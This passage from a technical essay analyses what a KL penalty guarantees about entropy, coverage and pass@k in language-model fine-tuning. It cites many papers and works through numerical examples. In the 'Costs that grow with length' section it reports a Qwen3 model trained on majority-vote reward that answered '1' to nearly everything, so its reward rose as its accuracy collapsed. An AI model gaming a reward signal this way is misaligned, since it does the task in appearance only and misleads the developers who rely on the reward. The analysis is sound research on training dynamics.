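for every α above 1. As α grows without limit, this becomes the min-entropy guarantee. At α = 2, the Rényi entropy is −log of the chance that two independent samples from the reference are identical. In Example B it is 21.1 nats, so a budget of 1 nat leaves at least 19.1. The best choice of α for each budget gives the frontier exactly, as Bercher's formula for the minimum KL implies. Shayevitz (2010), in *A Note on a Characterization of Rényi Measures*, defines Rényi entropy through an optimisation of this kind over ordinary entropy and KL.

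For a real model, taking the most probable token at each step gives only an upper bound on the min-entropy. If that bound is below k, the guarantee is certainly empty, but a bound above k doesn't show that the budget offers any protection.

### Bounds based on the number of outputs

One argument that the KL penalty protects entropy is that entropy changes continuously with the distribution, so a policy close to the reference must have similar entropy. In 2023 some researchers used this argument to explain results from OpenAI's models. On four prompts that called for a random integer, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Entropy collapsed more clearly on two of the prompts in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had instead fine-tuned on highly rated samples.

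The researchers acknowledged that the constants in their bound might be too large for the bound to matter. Any proof that assumes a bounded slope for −x log x, the entropy contributed by an output with probability x, has a more basic problem. The slope is −log x − 1, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and nearly every long response has a probability close to zero.

A correct version has two steps. The first uses total variation, d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality, which *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) states in its general form, gives

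d ≤ √(KL/2)

The second step limits the entropy difference. If there are N possible outputs,

|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ d · log(N − 1) + h(d)

where h(d) = −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability d, at most 0.69 nats. If only an upper limit on d is known, it can replace d as long as it does not exceed 1 − 1/N.

*Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (Sason, 2012) gives a short proof, whose earliest version it credits to Zhang, that one model's entropy can exceed the other's by at most h(d) + d log(N − 1) nats. Here N is the number of possible outputs, and d is the probability that two outputs, one drawn from each model, differ when the draws are linked to match as often as possible. Someone who has seen one output needs at most h(d) nats to learn whether the other differs. If it does, which happens with probability d, they need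 at most another log(N − 1) nats to learn which of the remaining outputs it is.

Audenaert's *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy* proves the quantum version of the bound, which includes ordinary probabilities, and shows that no better bound is possible from d and N alone. The pair of distributions that reaches the bound is much like Example A. One always gives the same output, while the other gives that output with probability 1 − d and spreads the rest evenly over the other outputs.

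The guarantee depends heavily on N, the number of possible outputs. The integers from 0 to 100 give N = 101. Responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give N = 50,000¹⁰⁰, whose logarithm is about 1,082 nats.

| Reverse KL | Largest d allowed | Entropy change allowed, 101 integers | Entropy change allowed, 100-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.58 | 77 |
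| 0.1 | 0.224 | 1.56 | 242 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 3.86 | 766 |
| 2 or more | 1 | no limit below 4.62 | no limit below 1,082 |

The argument has some force for a single integer. A model that chooses evenly among 101 integers has 4.62 nats of entropy, and a KL of 0.1 nats guarantees it keeps about two thirds of that. The researchers' data concerned such choices. But the bound guarantees no remaining entropy once the KL on the prompt reaches 2 nats, and for whole responses it is very weak at any KL a training run is likely to report. For a KL of 0.1 nats, it allows a loss of 242 nats, more than twice the entropy of Example B's reference.

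Replacing the two loose inequalities with a tight bound still allows a large entropy loss. In *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, Reeb and Wolf (2013) found the smallest KL compatible with a given entropy difference and number of possible outputs. Their result lowers the maximum entropy loss for 101 integers at a KL of 0.1 nats from 1.56 nats to about 1.16, but barely changes the maximum for 100-token responses. In their worst case, both distributions have the same common output and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. For example, suppose there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses and training raises a stock reply's probability from 0.176 to 0.824. The KL is 1 nat, and the entropy falls from about 892 nats to 191.

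Reeb and Wolf also showed that any useful bound must depend on N, the number of possible outputs. For any fixed entropy loss, the KL needed in the worst case shrinks towards zero as N grows. With 100-token responses, a KL of 0.004 nats can be enough to lose 50 nats of entropy. If responses have no maximum length, N is infinite and total variation alone does not limit the change in entropy. Ho and Yeung (2010), in *The interplay between entropy and variational distance*, make the same point about finite sets of unrestricted size, where two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still differ in entropy by any amount.

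The variance of surprise, V, explains the dependence on N. Reeb and Wolf proved that V is less than ¼ · log²(N − 1) + 1. This limit is 6.3 for the 101 integers and about 293,000 for the 100-token responses. The larger V is, the less KL the first nats of entropy loss require, so when the set of outputs is huge, some references can lose entropy with very little KL. Example B's V of 746 is far below its limit, which is why it loses much less entropy at a given KL than the table above shows.

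More information about the distributions can tighten the bound. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* includes a version for cases where no single output accounts for much of the change, and *Continuity of entropies via integral representations* (2024) uses the largest probability in one of the distributions. Both require information beyond the KL. For 100-token responses, the first version halves the main term only if every response accounts for less than about e⁻⁵⁴¹ of the total change, and nobody would know that about a policy without studying its probabilities closely.

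### Full support

A policy can lose most of its entropy and still have full support, meaning that every output keeps some probability. Every tempered distribution has full support, and in Example A the policy that keeps 10.7 of its 50 nats can still produce all e⁵⁰ ordinary replies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that the best policy cannot collapse because it has full support. It comes close to making the point above in a remark after the proof, which notes that the policy concentrates near the highest-reward actions as the KL coefficient approaches zero but keeps full support.

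To repair the argument, we can ask how much of its reference probability each output keeps. If every output keeps at least a fraction c, the policy is a mixture of the reference, with weight c, and some other distribution. Entropy is concave, so the policy keeps at least c times the reference's entropy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy satisfies this with c = e^(−1/β). With β = 1, it keeps at least 37% of the entropy. With β = 0.01, c is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an output could remain in the support but be too improbable to ever be sampled in practice.

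The game in the paper adds an entropy bonus as a second safeguard. With a KL coefficient τ and a bonus coefficient c_H, the best policy starts from the reference raised to the power τ/(τ + c_H). Because this power is below 1, it flattens the reference before the rewards sharpen it. The bonus may well protect diversity in that game, but a developer who uses only the KL penalty doesn't get that protection.

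### Costs that grow with length

*Don't Peek at the Answer* proves a lemma that the KL of collapse grows with length, under the assumption that collapse shifts the policy at a constant fraction of positions. Example B satisfies that assumption, but the KL needed for total collapse there grows only at the min-entropy per token, which is about a tenth of the entropy per token. A budget of 10 nats rules out total collapse of a 1,000-token response, but it still allows the policy to lose about 370 of its 1,016 nats of entropy by making small changes at every position.

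The assumption fails in Example A. If the stock reply is a refusal, the policy may need to differ from the reference only in the first few words. After "I'm sorry, but", the reference would probably continue with a refusal, so the later tokens add almost nothing to the KL. The min-entropy per token then approaches zero as the other replies get longer.

The penalty a training program calculates can be even smaller. *Don't Peek at the Answer* uses the estimator common in GRPO, which adds r − log r − 1 for each sampled token, where r is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy in Example B always chooses the top token, r is 0.9 at every position and each token adds 0.005. The total over 100 tokens is 0.54 nats, but the true KL is 10.5. The estimator is right on average only if the policy can still produce every token that the reference can. If the policy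 instead gives the top token a probability of 0.999, the average is correct, but almost all of it comes from the rare samples of other tokens. About nine responses in ten contain only top tokens, so their penalty is around half a nat when the true KL is 10.

However, the paper also has a lemma showing that a policy can collapse its final answers without changing its reasoning, in which case only the few answer tokens add to the KL. This matches the paper's experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by majority vote, which rewards answers that agree with most of the other attempts. The model came to answer "1" to nearly every problem, although only about 2.4% of the correct answers were 1. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. With the stated KL coefficient of 0.005, that rise in reward could offset about 128 nats of KL in the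 paper's formulation, which is more than it would take to collapse a 1,000-token response in Example B.

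## What a KL budget guarantees about coverage

A policy can keep nearly all of its entropy and still stop producing a particular kind of output, such as correct proofs or stories with unhappy endings. Coverage is the probability that the policy still gives to such sets of outputs, which the reference could produce. A KL budget guarantees some coverage of a set only if the set makes up a large share of what the reference produces.

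### Discarding part of the reference

Suppose the policy keeps only the outputs in some set S, to which the reference gives total probability s, and leaves their relative probabilities alone. Each output in S becomes 1/s times more probable, so the log ratio is the same for all of them and

KL(q‖p) = log 1/s

Discarding half of the reference's probability therefore takes 0.69 nats, discarding 90% takes 2.30, and discarding 99% takes 4.61. When S has one member, the distribution collapses onto a single output.

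No other policy that stays within S has a smaller KL. If p_S is the reference restricted to S, any such policy satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) + log 1/s

and the first term is zero only when q is p_S itself. Dymetman applies this to the set of correct outputs and calls the restricted reference the filtered model.

A developer can produce the restriction by sampling from the reference until an output passes a test. This takes 1/s draws on average, so the KL is the log of that average. Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate the KL without knowing any output's probability. If the first output to pass is draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL on average.

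### How much the policy has to keep

The converse comes from the data-processing inequality, which says that merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence. Take any set of outputs A and record only whether an output belongs to it. Each model then becomes a biased coin. If b = p(A) and a = q(A), the inequality gives

KL(q‖p) ≥ a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If the policy has dropped A completely, a is zero and the right side is log 1/(1 − b). A budget of k nats therefore guarantees A some probability only if p(A) is above 1 − e^(−k). The table lists this threshold and the least probability the policy can give to sets of three sizes.

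| KL budget (nats) | Threshold for p(A) | Least q(A) if p(A) = 50% | If p(A) = 90% | If p(A) = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 28% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 4.8% | 50% | 78% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 0 | 31% | 64% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 0 | 4.9% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are exact because a policy can reach them by rescaling the probabilities of A and its complement while keeping the relative probabilities within each the same. A budget of 0.11 nats is enough for a policy to eliminate a style of answer that makes up 10% of the reference's outputs. With 5 nats, it can eliminate even a set that has 99% of the reference's probability.

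The same thresholds apply to a KL averaged over prompts. Because both models receive the same prompts, the average KL equals the KL between their distributions over prompt–response pairs, and A can be any set of these pairs. If 5% of the reference's responses across a prompt set contain a warning, an average KL of about 0.05 nats is enough to remove every warning.

### How much can move onto a rare set

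The same inequality limits movement in the other direction. For a rare set it simplifies to

q(A) ≤ (k + 0.69) / log(1/p(A))

If the reference produces some behaviour once in a million outputs, log(1/p(A)) is 13.8, and a budget of 1 nat limits the behaviour to 12% of the policy's outputs. Solving the inequality exactly lowers the limit to 9.5%. The exact limit is 1.2% for a budget of 0.1 nats and 41% for 5 nats.

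Reverse KL thus limits new behaviour better than it preserves old behaviour. At 1 nat, the policy can drop almost two thirds of the reference's behaviour, but it can't make a one-in-a-million behaviour common. That suits the penalty's other purpose, which is to keep outputs within the range where the reward model is valid. The limit is less reassuring if the rare behaviour is harmful, since going from one in a million to 1.2% is a roughly 12,000-fold increase.

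### Best-of-n sampling, which loses coverage but little entropy

In best-of-n sampling, the selected output comes from the worst-scoring half of the reference's distribution only if all n draws do. With 16 draws, the probability of this is 1/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000, so in practice the policy no longer covers that half of the distribution.

The KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues prove this assuming that no two outputs have the same reward and that the number of possible outputs is finite. They also show that the true KL is below this bound by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two samples from the reference are identical. For the reference in Example B, with its 100 independent tokens, this gap is less than a millionth of a nat.

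The entropy hardly changes. If the reward is unrelated to how probable an output is, the selected outputs are about as probable under the reference as any others, and the entropy loss is about equal to the KL. In Example B, the entropy would fall from 101.6 nats to 99.8, so a developer who tracked only entropy would see a fall of less than 2%.

A policy can also lose much of its entropy while keeping its coverage, so neither measure can replace the other. In Example A, the policy that gives the stock reply half the time and otherwise answers like the reference has lost almost half of its entropy. But every output keeps at least half of its reference probability, so a user who draws twice as many samples can expect to see each output at least as many times as with the reference.

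Coverage also depends on how a policy reaches a given KL. Sampling until an output scores in the top 16% has the same KL as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, but never returns an output from the other 84%. Best-of-16 returns one about 6% of the time. When individual outputs are rare, best-of-16 also beats a fresh sample from the reference slightly more often, 94% of the time against 92%.

### Stories that all end in a wedding

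People who study mode collapse have long discussed a model whose stories all end in a wedding party. Such a model might have plenty of entropy at each token, since there are many ways to tell a story that ends in a wedding, but its users would still complain that the stories are all the same.

Restricting the reference model p to the set W of stories that end in a wedding gives a policy with a reverse KL of log 1/p(W) from p. Suppose 100 kinds of ending, including a wedding, are equally likely under p, and the rest of the story has 295.4 nats of entropy whatever the ending. The ending adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, for a total of 300. The restricted policy therefore has a KL of 4.6 nats and an entropy of 295.4 nats. Over a 1,000-token story, losing 99 of the 100 kinds of ending lowers the entropy per token from 0.300 to 0.295 nats.

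The data-processing inequality limits how much variety the endings can lose, because the KL between the two models' endings can't exceed the KL between their stories. The 100 endings are equally likely, so a budget of 1 nat leaves at least 3.6 nats of entropy in the choice of ending, or about 37 effective endings. But a choice like this has only a few nats of entropy, so a budget that is tiny relative to the entropy of a long response can eliminate all of it.

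Wording and meaning also separate in real models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training. On story prompts, lexical variety scored 0.23 in the base model and 0.80 in the reasoning model, while semantic variety, based on distances between sentence embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the semantic loss across tasks, and the reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. The result shows that the two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions, but not how a KL penalty would have affected either.

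Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured something close to the wedding example. They had a language model label each story by attributes such as location, genre and main character's name, then computed the entropy of the labels. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models had much lower label entropy than their base models. With ordinary prompting, larger tuned models had lower label entropy than smaller ones, although larger base models were more varied. Springer and colleagues remark that a KL constraint doesn't specify which properties of the distribution to preserve. By the formula, the KL is the same whether the policy drops 99% of endings or 99% of phrasings that nobody would miss.

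Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards can also reduce the variety of meanings in a model's outputs. *BODHI* (2026) compared models trained this way with the distilled models they came from, sampling 128 continuations from each of 200 shared openings. The trained models' continuations fell into fewer clusters of meaning, and in three of four model pairs, semantic variety dropped more than syntactic variety.

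In practice, entropy per token still strongly predicts semantic diversity, according to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), which found the relationship almost three times as steep in fine-tuned models. However, according to the survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models wrote code that varied less in vocabulary and syntax but more in what the valid programs did, mainly because more of the programs were valid. The wedding example therefore shows an outcome that a KL budget permits, but whether it happens depends on the training data and the reward.

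### Cheap openings

A policy that writes one token at a time can't simply decide on a wedding ending, but it can choose an opening that leads there. The chain rule splits the KL over token positions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_t E_{y∼q}[ KL( q(· | y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ p(· | y₁ … y_{t−1}) ) ]

If the policy differs from the reference only in the first few tokens, every later term is zero, so the whole KL comes from those tokens, even if they determine most of what follows.

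Suppose the reference begins 5% of its stories with a particular phrase. After that phrase, 98% of stories end in a wedding, compared with 1% after any other opening. A policy that always begins with the phrase and otherwise follows the reference has a KL of log 1/0.05, or 3.0 nats, and 98% of its stories end in a wedding. Any policy that reaches 98% needs at least 2.7 nats, so fixing the opening uses only about 0.3 nats more than the minimum. Over a 1,000-token story, 3.0 nats averages 0.003 nats per token.

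Always choosing the same opening can also remove entropy. In the earlier example, where "a" leads to one ending and "b" to ten, always choosing "a" takes 0.92 nats of KL and removes all 2.05 nats of entropy.

Evidence suggests that training often changes how responses begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the distribution of the first few tokens, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that first-token entropy and the semantic diversity of whole outputs fell during reinforcement learning. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. Instruction tuning and preference training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of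 a response.

Yang and colleagues suspect that this training steers the model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead to low-entropy continuations already present in the base model. They tested this by having the base Llama-3-70B write most of each response, with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of the supplied words came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly. This supports their hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the steering takes little KL, because they infer that the supplied openings had low probability under the base model. An opening with a reference probability of one in a thousand would take 6.9 nats, though the rest of the response could then follow the reference with no further KL.

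### What forward KL and chi-squared divergence guarantee

Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs, so it responds directly when the policy stops producing some of them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise with the coverage profile, the share of one distribution's probability that lies on outputs another makes at least N times rarer. They use it to compare training data with a pretrained model, but their inequality holds for any two distributions. For a reference and a policy it reads

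P_{y∼p}[ p(y)/q(y) ≥ N ] ≤ KL(p‖q) / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

for N of 2 or more. At a forward KL of 1 nat, at most 28% of the reference's probability can lie on outputs that the policy has made 100 times rarer. Chen and colleagues also show, with a pair of two-outcome distributions, that the bound is nearly tight.

Data processing gives the exact maximum for both directions of KL. The table shows it at a divergence of 1 nat.

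| Outputs made rarer by a factor of at least | Largest share of the reference, reverse KL of 1 nat | Largest share, forward KL of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 58% |
| 100 | 65% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 7.8% |

The share shrinks towards zero as the factor grows under forward KL, but it never falls below 63% under reverse KL, because the policy can drop that much entirely. However, a low forward KL doesn't guarantee high entropy, because forward KL also stays low in the partial collapses described earlier.

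Chi-squared divergence gives a different kind of protection. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, work with the coverage coefficient

C = E_{y∼q}[ q(y)/p(y) ]

which is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence as they define it. Reverse KL averages the log of this ratio and so can't exceed log C. Restricting the reference to a set of probability s gives C = 1/s. A limit of C = e, which implies a reverse KL of at most 1 nat, therefore still lets the policy discard 63% of the reference's probability. The gain is at the other end. Under that limit a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to only 0.13% of outputs, compared with 9.5% under a reverse KL of 1 nat. Collapse onto a stock reply with probability 0.001 has a KL of 6.9 nats but a C of 1,000.

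Coverage has a different meaning in the main theorem of Huang and colleagues. They train a policy on n pairs of responses sampled from the reference and labeled with human preferences, then bound how far its true reward can fall short of any comparison policy's. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coefficient. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in reward into probabilities of winning. It also assumes that the set of available policies contains the optimum and that their implied rewards have a bounded range. The theorem guarantees that the policy won't exploit errors in the reward model, but not that it will keep producing what the reference produced.

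The best policy under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some outputs zero probability. Huang and colleagues' method prevents this by adding a KL term. If rewards range from 0 to R, their best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor between about e^(−R/β) and 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is about 11, compared with 22,000 for a KL penalty alone. Under their method, a stock reply that starts at 0.1% could therefore reach only about 1%. The lower limit is 0.00005 for both the combined penalty and KL alone, so adding the chi-squared term limits collapse onto rare outputs but doesn't help keep other outputs available.

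### What coverage means for pass@k

When a program can check answers, a model only has to be right once in several attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The k here is a number of attempts and has nothing to do with the KL budget, so n stands for the number of attempts below. If the policy gives the set of correct outputs a probability of c on some problem, then

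pass@n = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Many attempts can make up for a low c but not for a c of zero, so the coverage threshold applies directly to pass@k. If the reference is right 90% of the time on a problem and the KL there is 1 nat, the policy is still right at least 31% of the time and its pass@16 is at least 99.7%. If the reference is right half the time, the same budget allows a policy that is never right, so it guarantees nothing about pass@k for any number of attempts.

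Coverage is easiest to lose on hard problems. A reference that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99.4%, but a policy can lose every correct answer at a KL of 0.05 nats. A reward that detects correct answers doesn't favor this loss on a training problem, but it might happen as a side effect of training on others. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a success rate that rises from 60% to 95%, and half are hard, with a success rate that falls from 5% to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 32.5% to 47.5%, while average pass@100 falls from 99.7% to 50%. These changes require an average KL of only 0.19 nats. Dymetman cites several studies in which models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their base models on one attempt and worse on many.

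Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is both sufficient and necessary for success with repeated sampling. With the reference as the standard of comparison, the coverage profile at M is the share of the reference's probability that lies on outputs the policy has made at least M times rarer. If this share is at most half, then with 2M · log(1/ε) attempts the policy's success rate falls short of the reference's single-attempt rate by at most the share plus ε. At a forward KL of 1 nat, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 922 attempts are enough to bring the policy within 29 percentage points of the reference's rate. Conversely, for any number of attempts n, there is some way of marking outputs right or wrong for which the policy falls short by at least half the coverage profile at 2n.

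They also found a case where coverage worsened while KL fell. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, where 90% of the problems followed one rule and 10% the opposite rule. The models couldn't learn to tell the two kinds apart. Forward KL from the training data fell throughout, but in the second half of training the models improved on the common kind by getting worse at the rare kind. Coverage peaked partway through training, and for large n the coverage profile predicted pass@n better than KL did.

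Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. A policy that always writes the same correct proof scores 100% whether it gets one attempt or a thousand. If the reference gave that proof a probability of 0.001, the policy has a KL of 6.9 nats. If the reference was right 30% of the time overall, the filtered model, which keeps every correct proof in its original proportion, also scores 100% but has a KL of 1.2 nats.

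## Which policy the KL-regularised objective selects

A policy can lose most of its entropy at a small reverse KL, but training won't necessarily produce one that does. The usual objective, expected reward minus β times the reverse KL, has one best policy for each prompt. That policy's entropy depends on the reward and the reference as well as on β.

### The optimal policy

Let R(y) be the reward for output y. Writing the KL as an average and moving the reward inside its logarithm turns the objective into

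J(q) = −β · E_{y∼q}[ log( q(y) / (p(y) · e^(R(y)/β)) ) ]

The expression p(y) · e^(R(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

q*(y) = p(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL in the second term is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the unique best policy. It is often called the target because maximising the objective means fitting the policy to q*.

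For example, the reference might answer red, blue and yellow with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, where blue and yellow earn a reward of 1 and red earns 0. With β = 0.5, the target policy multiplies the probabilities of blue and yellow by e², or about 7.4, then rescales all three to sum to 1. This gives red 12% and blue and yellow 44% each.

The last equation also shows that a policy q scores β KL(q‖q*) below the best possible value. At β = 0.001, a policy 10 nats from the target q* scores only 0.01 below the best value.

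### The target as a Bayesian posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the factor e^(R(y)/β) represents the evidence, and the target is the posterior. For example, if β = 1 and R(y) is the log probability that text y is inoffensive, the target is the reference conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

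Korbak et al. argue that the KL penalty preserves diversity by changing which policy is optimal. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or on some mixture of outputs that tie for first place. This would be true even with perfect exploration and a perfectly accurate reward. With the penalty, training instead approximates a posterior, which can be spread over many outputs. They also argue that reinforcement learning is an inadequate framework for fine-tuning language models.

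The formula supports a weaker conclusion, because a posterior can be very narrow when the evidence is strong. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 raises the evidence factor to the power of 1,000, as if the same evidence had been observed independently 1,000 times, so the posterior may keep little of the prior's variety.

Some alignment researchers also questioned whether low entropy is a problem. They argued that the best action is usually not random, so a model should often give whichever output looks best given what it knows. If a user wants ten different samples, a developer could reward the model for solving the problem given that its earlier attempts had failed. They saw staying close to web text as a shortcut to diversity that a better reward would replace. They valued the KL penalty more for maintaining exploration and for slowing the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

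Defenders of the Bayesian view replied that nobody has a perfect reward. The reference contains knowledge about human text that the reward model lacks, and a policy that stays near it depends less on the reward model's mistakes. They also acknowledged that the answer depends on whether the developer wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution of texts. The two sides disagree about what to aim for, but both can accept the formula, under which the reward determines how much variety the target has.

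### How reward differences narrow the target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* analyses the target by comparing outputs in pairs. The constant Z cancels, leaving

log( q*(y₁)/q*(y₂) ) = log( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )/β

The odds between two responses therefore change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and a reward model scores one 0.1 higher, the target policy effectively never produces the other.

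The optimal policy favours a less probable output over a more probable one if the less probable output's reward is higher by more than β times the gap in their reference log-probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example of two outputs with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In their simulation, the policy favoured the first output at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

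When there are many outputs, even small differences in reward can leave the target with little entropy. Suppose the rewards of the reference's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that reward is unrelated to probability. The target then has a reverse KL of σ²/(2β²) from the reference, and its entropy loss is about the same. With σ = 0.1, the loss is 2 nats at β = 0.05, 12.5 nats at β = 0.02 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. If the reference has 50 nats of entropy, the target would have almost none left at β = 0.01. This calculation treats the rewards as independent, but real reward models tend to give similar responses similar scores, so the target might concentrate on a family of similar responses rather than a single one.

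When two outputs have equal rewards, the second term of the formula is zero, so their relative odds are the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure of diversity. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability, and equal rewards never make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. In one simulation, the reference gave one correct answer 15 times the probability of another, and training left that ratio unchanged.

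A developer who only wants to keep the reference's diversity would judge this case differently, because equal rewards preserve the reference's proportions among correct answers, including any imbalance. The target therefore spreads probability among correct answers as widely or as narrowly as the reference does. If one correct answer has 99% of the probability that the reference gives to correct answers, it keeps that share in the target.

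Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the formula but not the result for equal rewards. The target becomes

q(y) = β · p(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. A reward gap no longer has an exponential effect. At β = 0.001, a lead of 0.1 still produces the near-total collapse described earlier, but someone who draws a few hundred samples would probably see some of the other outputs. Under reverse KL, they would never see one unless the leading output was astronomically improbable under the reference.

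### Right-or-wrong rewards and the filtered model

Many reasoning tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good.

The penalty breaks the tie. If the reference succeeds with probability A, the target's success rate is

A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

As β approaches zero, the target's probability of giving a correct answer approaches 1, while the odds between correct answers stay fixed. Dymetman proves that the target converges to the filtered model, which is the reference conditioned on a correct output. The filtered model's reverse KL from the reference is log(1/A), where A is the reference's probability of giving a correct answer.

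The convergence is fast. With A = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the target gives a wrong answer about once in 50 million attempts. Reducing β to 0.001 barely changes the target unless the reference hardly ever succeeds, but it makes the penalty for missing the target 50 times smaller, because the objective falls by β for each nat of KL divergence from the target.

The β needed to reach a given success rate depends on how often the reference already succeeds. Dymetman calculates that a 90% success rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, no finite β gives exactly 90%, because any reward for correctness raises the rate further. He suggests that developers choose a success rate and derive β from it, though this requires an estimate of A, the reference's success rate.

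For exact right-or-wrong rewards, the target doesn't select one correct answer over the rest. If a policy repeats one proof when the reference could write many, some other part of the process must be the cause.

### The price of collapse in reward

Let f be the filtered model. For a policy that is always correct, the reverse KL is log(1/A) plus the policy's divergence from f, so moving from the filtered model to a single correct output y adds log(1/f(y)) nats. The reward is 1 in both cases, so the objective falls by

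β · log(1/f(y))

This is the penalty for collapse, in units of reward. If f(y) is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, the extra KL is 10 nats and the penalty at β = 0.001 is 0.01.

| Extra KL of collapse | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10 nats | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 nats | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A price above 1 is more than a right-or-wrong reward can ever repay. At the smaller coefficients, a minor feature of the reward can outweigh the price. Suppose that y earns a bonus Δ that no other correct output receives, perhaps for brevity or formatting. The target's odds of y against all other correct outputs are

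f(y)/(1 − f(y)) · e^(Δ/β)

The target gives y more than half of the probability once the bonus Δ exceeds β · log((1 − f(y))/f(y)). For a rare output, this threshold is almost exactly β · log(1/f(y)), the KL penalty for putting all probability on y. The share of y rises abruptly around the threshold. With f(y) = e⁻¹⁰ and β = 0.001, y gets 0.7% of the probability at a bonus of 0.005, half at 0.010, and 99% at 0.015.

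A difference in accuracy can also outweigh a larger KL penalty. The filtered model is never wrong, but a real policy with similar variety will make some mistakes. If a collapsed policy always gives the same correct answer but has 10 nats more KL, then at β = 0.001 it has the higher objective when the varied policy is wrong more than 1% of the time. At β = 0.05, the varied policy would have to be wrong more than half the time.

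A narrow policy can have three causes. The target policy may itself be narrow, because the reference is narrow or because some outputs receive slightly more reward than others. The target may be broad but impossible for the model to represent. Or the model may be able to represent it, but the optimiser reaches a different policy and the penalty is too weak to bring it back. Collapse follows from solving the training problem correctly only in the first case.

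### When the model can't represent the target

Discarding the reference's wrong answers is simple, but writing only correct ones directly, one token at a time and in the same proportions, is harder. By Bayes' rule, the filtered model's probability for the next token is

p(next token | text so far) · P(correct | text so far, next token) / P(correct | text so far)

To match the filtered distribution, a policy has to account at every step for how likely the reference would be to reach a correct answer from there. For a hard proof, that could mean predicting an error hundreds of tokens before it occurs. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some autoregressive models and simple checks, no autoregressive model can match the filtered distribution. A policy that always writes one known correct answer doesn't need to make such predictions.

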